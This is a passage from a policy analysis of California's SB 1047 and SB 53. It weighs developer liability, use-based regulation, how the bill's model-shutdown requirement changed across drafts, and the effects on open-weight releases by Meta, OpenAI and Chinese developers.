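Wiener denied that it was. In an interview with Lawfare, he said that developers "can be sued today" and that the liability they already faced was "profoundly broader" than anything in the bill. He was referring to tort law, under which people can sue over injuries caused by someone else's carelessness. Tort law applies to models and harms of any size.

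Ramaswamy replied that contracts between software companies and their users usually bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. That is true, but it matters little for SB 1047, which mostly concerned death, injury and property damage. Someone who loses power because of a cyberattack on the grid has also probably never signed a contract with the developer of the model involved.

Casado's argument was stronger when he said that the bill regulated developers before their products reached the public. He noted that even strict product liability applies only once a company has sold or distributed something defective. His reference to "30 to 40 years of policy" is most accurate on this point. A careless software company could already owe damages, but the makers of general-purpose software had not needed a safety plan that the state could enforce before anyone was hurt.

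Some supporters thought the bill made developers liable too rarely. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, a May commentary republished by the Institute for Law & AI, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) wanted developers to pay for the harm their models caused even if they had been careful. He argued that California would find it hard to prove a developer's precautions were inadequate if nobody had yet thought of better ones. Courts already impose this rule, called strict liability, for activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thought training the largest models was such an activity.

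Weil also objected to basing penalties on training costs, because an expensive model is not necessarily a risky one. Casado made a similar argument about thresholds. The August amendments moved the bill further from what Weil wanted.

Weil started from the premise that nobody knows how to make these models reliably safe. Casado disagreed, and wrote in his December essay that AI "appears to be tremendously safe". On liability, he complained that it was unclear what a best effort at safety meant and that courts would decide. Strict liability would remove that problem, because a court would no longer need to compare a startup's precautions with Anthropic's. But it would expose the startup to far larger claims, including for accidents it could not have prevented. Weil answered that if a model's benefits exceed its harms, building it should still be profitable.

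### Regulating uses instead

Casado wanted the law to apply to what people do with AI. Besides rules on deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, he suggested in the 2024 interview that privacy law might have to be extended to personal data a model could reveal. Otherwise he would rely on existing law.

His firm made this its general position. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, gave the standard analogy that no single law regulates how computers are built, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable for it. On a16z's podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?* in January 2026, Casado, Perault and Ramaswamy argued that even the definition of AI keeps changing, so rules on development are full of loopholes and soon out of date. This objection is weaker against SB 1047 than against some other laws because, although the bill defined AI very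 broadly, its main duties depended on computing operations and dollars, which are easier to measure.

Regulating how AI is used works well when the wrongdoer is identifiable and can pay, as with a company that uses AI to defraud its customers, but it works less well for catastrophes. Ramaswamy pointed out that federal law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. But someone who kills thousands of people cannot compensate the victims' families, and a person willing to die in the attack has little reason to fear prison. If a model does the damage while acting with little human oversight, there may be no user who intended harm.

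The practical case for making a large developer liable is that it has more money and can take precautions in advance. But Weil noted that a big enough disaster would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the threat of damages beyond that point gives it no further reason to be careful. He proposed compulsory insurance and punitive damages for near misses. SB 1047 allowed punitive damages but did not require insurance.

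Most of these questions do not arise under SB 53. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, does not report a serious incident, or departs from its own safety framework. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of that revenue per violation. The Attorney General can seek it even if no one was hurt, so in this respect SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 was after the August amendments.

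SB 53 imposes no general duty of reasonable care, and a court does not need to compare a company's framework with Anthropic's. A developer that followed its framework and made the required reports owes no penalty under SB 53, even if its model contributes to a catastrophe. The victims would have to sue under ordinary tort law, as they could before.

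## The shutdown requirement and open-weight models

Opponents called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch", and it alarmed people who build on open models. Casado seems to have said little about it. He did not mention it in the interview with Krishnan and Ramamurthy, and a search found no other statements by him about it. The detailed case against the requirement is in the August letter from Andreessen Horowitz, which Ramaswamy signed, so the argument is the firm's. Casado's argument about open models was about liability, and it is stronger than the firm's argument about shutdown.

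A company that runs a model on its own servers can shut it down for every user at once. If it publishes the model's weights, it can later take down its download page, but it cannot stop other people from running their copies offline. Building an off switch into the files would not help much, because whoever runs an open model also controls the software around it and can remove the switch. If the law required developers to be able to stop every copy, they could comply only by never publishing the weights.

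According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Fei-Fei Li argued that downstream developers would be unlikely to build on a model that someone else might shut down. She made the argument in an op-ed published before the August amendments. Whether she was right depends on which copies of a model the shutdown requirement covered.

### Which copies had to stop

In the text of 8 April, the California Legislature defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The bill's definition of a person included any individual or company, so on a literal reading the developer had to be able to stop a copy on a stranger's laptop. Only developers that could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities were exempt from the shutdown requirement. The April text would therefore have prevented the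 open release only of covered models whose developers could not reasonably exclude such capabilities.

On 5 June the California Legislature amended SB 1047's shutdown requirement, replacing "a person" with the original developer and the operators of large computing clusters. It also exempted copies that people had obtained under a licence offered to everyone on the same terms, without negotiation. Open-weight models usually come with licences of that kind.

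The legislature rewrote the definition again on 20 June, and the 3 July version, which Ramaswamy attacked, kept the new wording. That version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping "any of" three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model, and all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer". It no longer included the exemption for standard licences.

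Wiener had told a16z that the duty applied only to models within the developer's control. Ramaswamy replied that this was inaccurate because the control condition applied only to derivatives. But the July text also counted "an unmodified copy of a covered model" as a derivative, so a developer had to be able to shut down a downloaded copy only if the developer controlled it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the definition this way in June and wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy".

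The bill was drafted poorly enough to explain the dispute. The phrase "any of" even implied that a developer able to stop only the training had done enough. Brookings said opponents had misrepresented the scope of the kill switch, among other things. That criticism is fair to anyone who repeated the claim in September, but somewhat harsh when applied to a letter about the July wording.

The California Legislature settled the matter in August, when it changed "any of" to "all of" in the final text and added the words "controlled by a developer" to the covered model itself. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the amended bill, concludes from this that a developer that has released a model's weights has no duty to be able to shut down the copies that other people use.

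| Text of (2024) | What a full shutdown had to stop | Published copies on other people's machines |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Included, on a literal reading |
| 5 June | Copies held by the original developer or a cluster operator | Excluded; standard licences exempt even on clusters |
| 20 June and 3 July | "Any of": training, a covered model, derivatives the developer controls | Probably excluded, but badly worded |
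| Final | "All of": training, and the models and derivatives the developer controls | Excluded |

Some critics kept raising the shutdown objection after the bill had changed. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, an interview given while the bill was on Newsom's desk, the law professor Mark Lemley said that companies releasing open code could not track later changes or ensure that an "off switch" worked. By then the bill did not require them to make one work on other people's copies. His claim that compliance would still be a burden for them was more defensible.

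The final text did contain another shutdown duty, which a16z's letter did not mention. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the computing cluster had to be able to shut down any resources that the customer was using "to train or operate models". In the committee's June version, that duty had covered only resources used to train a covered model. So if a very large company ran a downloaded model on rented machines, its cloud provider, though not the model's developer, could still have shut it down. The rule did not apply to a startup renting ordinary amounts of computing power.

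### Timing, attackers and court orders

Ramaswamy also objected to the requirement that developers have the shutdown capability before training began. He thought it impractical to know in advance whether a model would be covered, so in effect every model would need a kill switch.

This was a reasonable complaint about the spring versions, in which coverage could depend on how well the finished model performed. By August coverage depended on operations and cost, which developers can estimate in advance. Only a developer near 10^26 operations would have been unsure, and it could have prepared for a shutdown anyway. That would not have taken much work at this stage, since before release all the copies are normally on machines that the developer owns or rents. The final text kept the timing, so the objection still applies to borderline cases.

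The letter's security argument was that attackers could exploit a kill switch as easily as regulators could, and Ramaswamy compared such a switch to a backdoor in encryption. The comparison would fit a mechanism hidden in every copy of a model, which a developer might have tried to build under the April wording. The final text required much less. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that developers could decide how to perform a shutdown. Presumably they would only have needed to be able to stop their own servers and revoke access, which staff at any company that hosts a model can already do.

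An intruder or an angry employee could misuse those controls, but this would cause an outage rather than expose everyone's secrets, as a backdoor in encryption does. An outage could still be serious if hospitals or power companies relied on the model. The final text required developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when they carried out a shutdown, but this would not restrain an attacker, so preventing misuse would have depended on the separate cybersecurity duty.

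Ramaswamy's stronger point, made in a separate part of the letter on civil liability, was that startups might suddenly lose access to a model they relied on if the Attorney General obtained a court order to shut it down. The bill at that stage explicitly included this remedy. Mondaq's *California Dreamin Will SB 1047 Curb AI Innovation*, a republished law firm note, lists orders to modify, fully shut down or delete a model among the remedies a court could grant.

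The legislature later removed those words, but a court could still have ordered a shutdown under the final text, which allowed injunctions and "any other relief" the court thought appropriate. In one respect, the final text was worse for startups. According to the June committee analysis, the bill at that stage let a court order a shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final text applied that condition to civil penalties but not to injunctions. It therefore didn't rule out a shutdown over a late report, although a judge would have weighed the damage to customers before taking a widely used model offline and would very probably not have done so for that reason.

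A startup can protect itself against a shutdown order by using open weights. An order against the developer would cut off customers who reach the model over the internet, but a company with its own downloaded copy could keep using it. The firm's argument about dependence therefore applies mainly to closed models. The risk of a shutdown also makes the supply of open models more valuable, and Casado feared that this supply would disappear.

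### Casado's case: liability would deter publication

In the interview, Casado said that if SB 1047 were in force, "you could argue that Meta would not release their open source models". He blamed the ambiguity around liability and, later, reporting duties. He said startups, academics and other researchers would lose because they depend on what companies such as Google and Meta give away. He cited Android as an example of how much the industry had gained from earlier releases.

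Even without the shutdown clause, developers of open models would have found SB 1047 harder to comply with than developers of closed ones. Suppose a developer learns a month after release that its model is helping people plan attacks. If the model is closed, the developer can block the users, add a filter or withdraw the model. If the weights are public, it can't do any of these things to copies already downloaded. The August amendments excused the developer from recalling those copies, but its duty to take reasonable care before release remained and extended to modified versions of the model. The developer of an open model would have had only one chance to meet that duty, and might have been held responsible for fine-tuning by strangers.

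SB 1047 would also have required developers to file an annual statement of compliance for as long as a model remained in public use or available for public use. A company could retire a closed model and stop filing, but it is unclear whether a company that had published its model's weights could ever have stopped.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, Wiener answered that the bill gave the work of reducing risk to the few companies upstream and left the rest of the open ecosystem alone. He pointed to the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and the amendments on models "controlled by the developer". These protected people who build on open models, but they did less for the companies Casado was talking about, which had to decide whether to publish such models.

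Supporters had a better reply on causation. The final text covered only harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model had caused or materially enabled. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage anyway. If so, publishing the weights would not have made the developer liable. And as Wiener had argued, people could already sue a careless developer under tort law.

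The bill did prohibit release when publishing a model would make a catastrophe more likely and the developer could not reduce the risk to a reasonable level, as its supporters intended. Casado's objection is strongest for models that are safe to publish but whose developers cannot be sure a court will agree. The number of such models would have depended on how well tests can detect dangerous capabilities and how cautious developers' lawyers are.

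### What Meta did in Europe

Casado offered one piece of evidence about what developers had done. He said twice that Meta had declined to release its models in the European Union, attributing this once to "similar legislation" and once to "ambiguity around the laws". Ramaswamy's letter cites the same decision and one by Apple.

In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its forthcoming multimodal Llama, which could handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Meta told the news site Axios that it was unsure how to train models on data from its European users while complying with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and that the AI Act was not the problem. A month earlier, the Irish privacy regulator had asked Meta to pause its plans to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta had done so.

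The rest of Meta's behaviour fits that explanation. Later in July it released Llama 3.1, a text-only model, in Europe as well as elsewhere, including the 405-billion-parameter version. If Meta had been withholding models for fear of liability for catastrophic misuse, it should have held back its most capable one first. Apple's case has even less to do with such liability, because the news report that Andreessen Horowitz cite concerns the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and features such as screen mirroring.

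The European episode shows that legal uncertainty can make a large company withhold an open model, which is part of what Casado claimed, but it does not show that AI safety liability had this effect. Meta could also exclude Europeans from its licence and still publish the model for everyone else. SB 1047 attached its duties to the developer, so excluding users in California would not have removed them. If the bill had deterred Meta, the company might have withheld the model worldwide.

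### Open weights after the veto

Meta continued to publish weights after Newsom's veto, including those of two Llama 4 models in April 2025. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing new safety concerns. Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, in April 2026 without publishing the weights.

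Casado feared this outcome, and it happened without SB 1047. SB 53 was in effect when Muse launched, but Zuckerberg had announced the change in attitude before Newsom signed it. Competition and the cost of training are also plausible reasons for keeping a model private. If SB 1047 had passed and Meta had then stopped publishing its models, that would therefore have been weak evidence against the bill. Meta's retreat doesn't prove that the bill would have been harmless, though, because a liability law might have brought the retreat on sooner.

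Many of the models that large companies give away are small. Google, for example, has published its Gemma models but kept the larger Gemini models closed. SB 1047 would not have applied to a model below its thresholds.

OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 was a more direct test of whether a developer can evaluate a model carefully and still release its weights. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version fell short of the "high" risk level in its own safety policy, and released the weights. SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to run similar tests for the effects of modification. But OpenAI ran its tests voluntarily and did not face the prospect of a Californian court reviewing its judgement, which was what worried Casado.

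By 2026 the best open models came from Chinese companies. Ramaswamy had warned in his letter that Chinese developers were catching up fast and that this was the worst time to burden American ones. He was right that they were catching up, but American developers lost the lead in open models without SB 1047 burdening them. DeepSeek's R1, which had done most to draw attention to Chinese open models, started from a base model trained with about 3% of the compute that SB 1047 set as its threshold. The bill would not have stopped anyone, in California or elsewhere, from publishing a model of that size, so startups would have kept a good source of open weights even if Meta had withdrawn.

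### Shutdown under SB 53

Wiener's second bill came close to including a weaker version of the requirement. In July 2025, *CalCompute* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The committee stressed that this was only a duty to disclose. A developer without that ability could have complied by saying so.

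Even that was gone by the September version of SB 53. The committee's analysis of that version, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists the duties the bill would impose, and they include neither a shutdown capability nor a disclosure about one. The closest is a requirement that large developers describe in their safety frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company with a closed model may well answer that it would switch the model off, while a company that has published its weights has to describe some other response. The law does not require it to be able to get the weights back.
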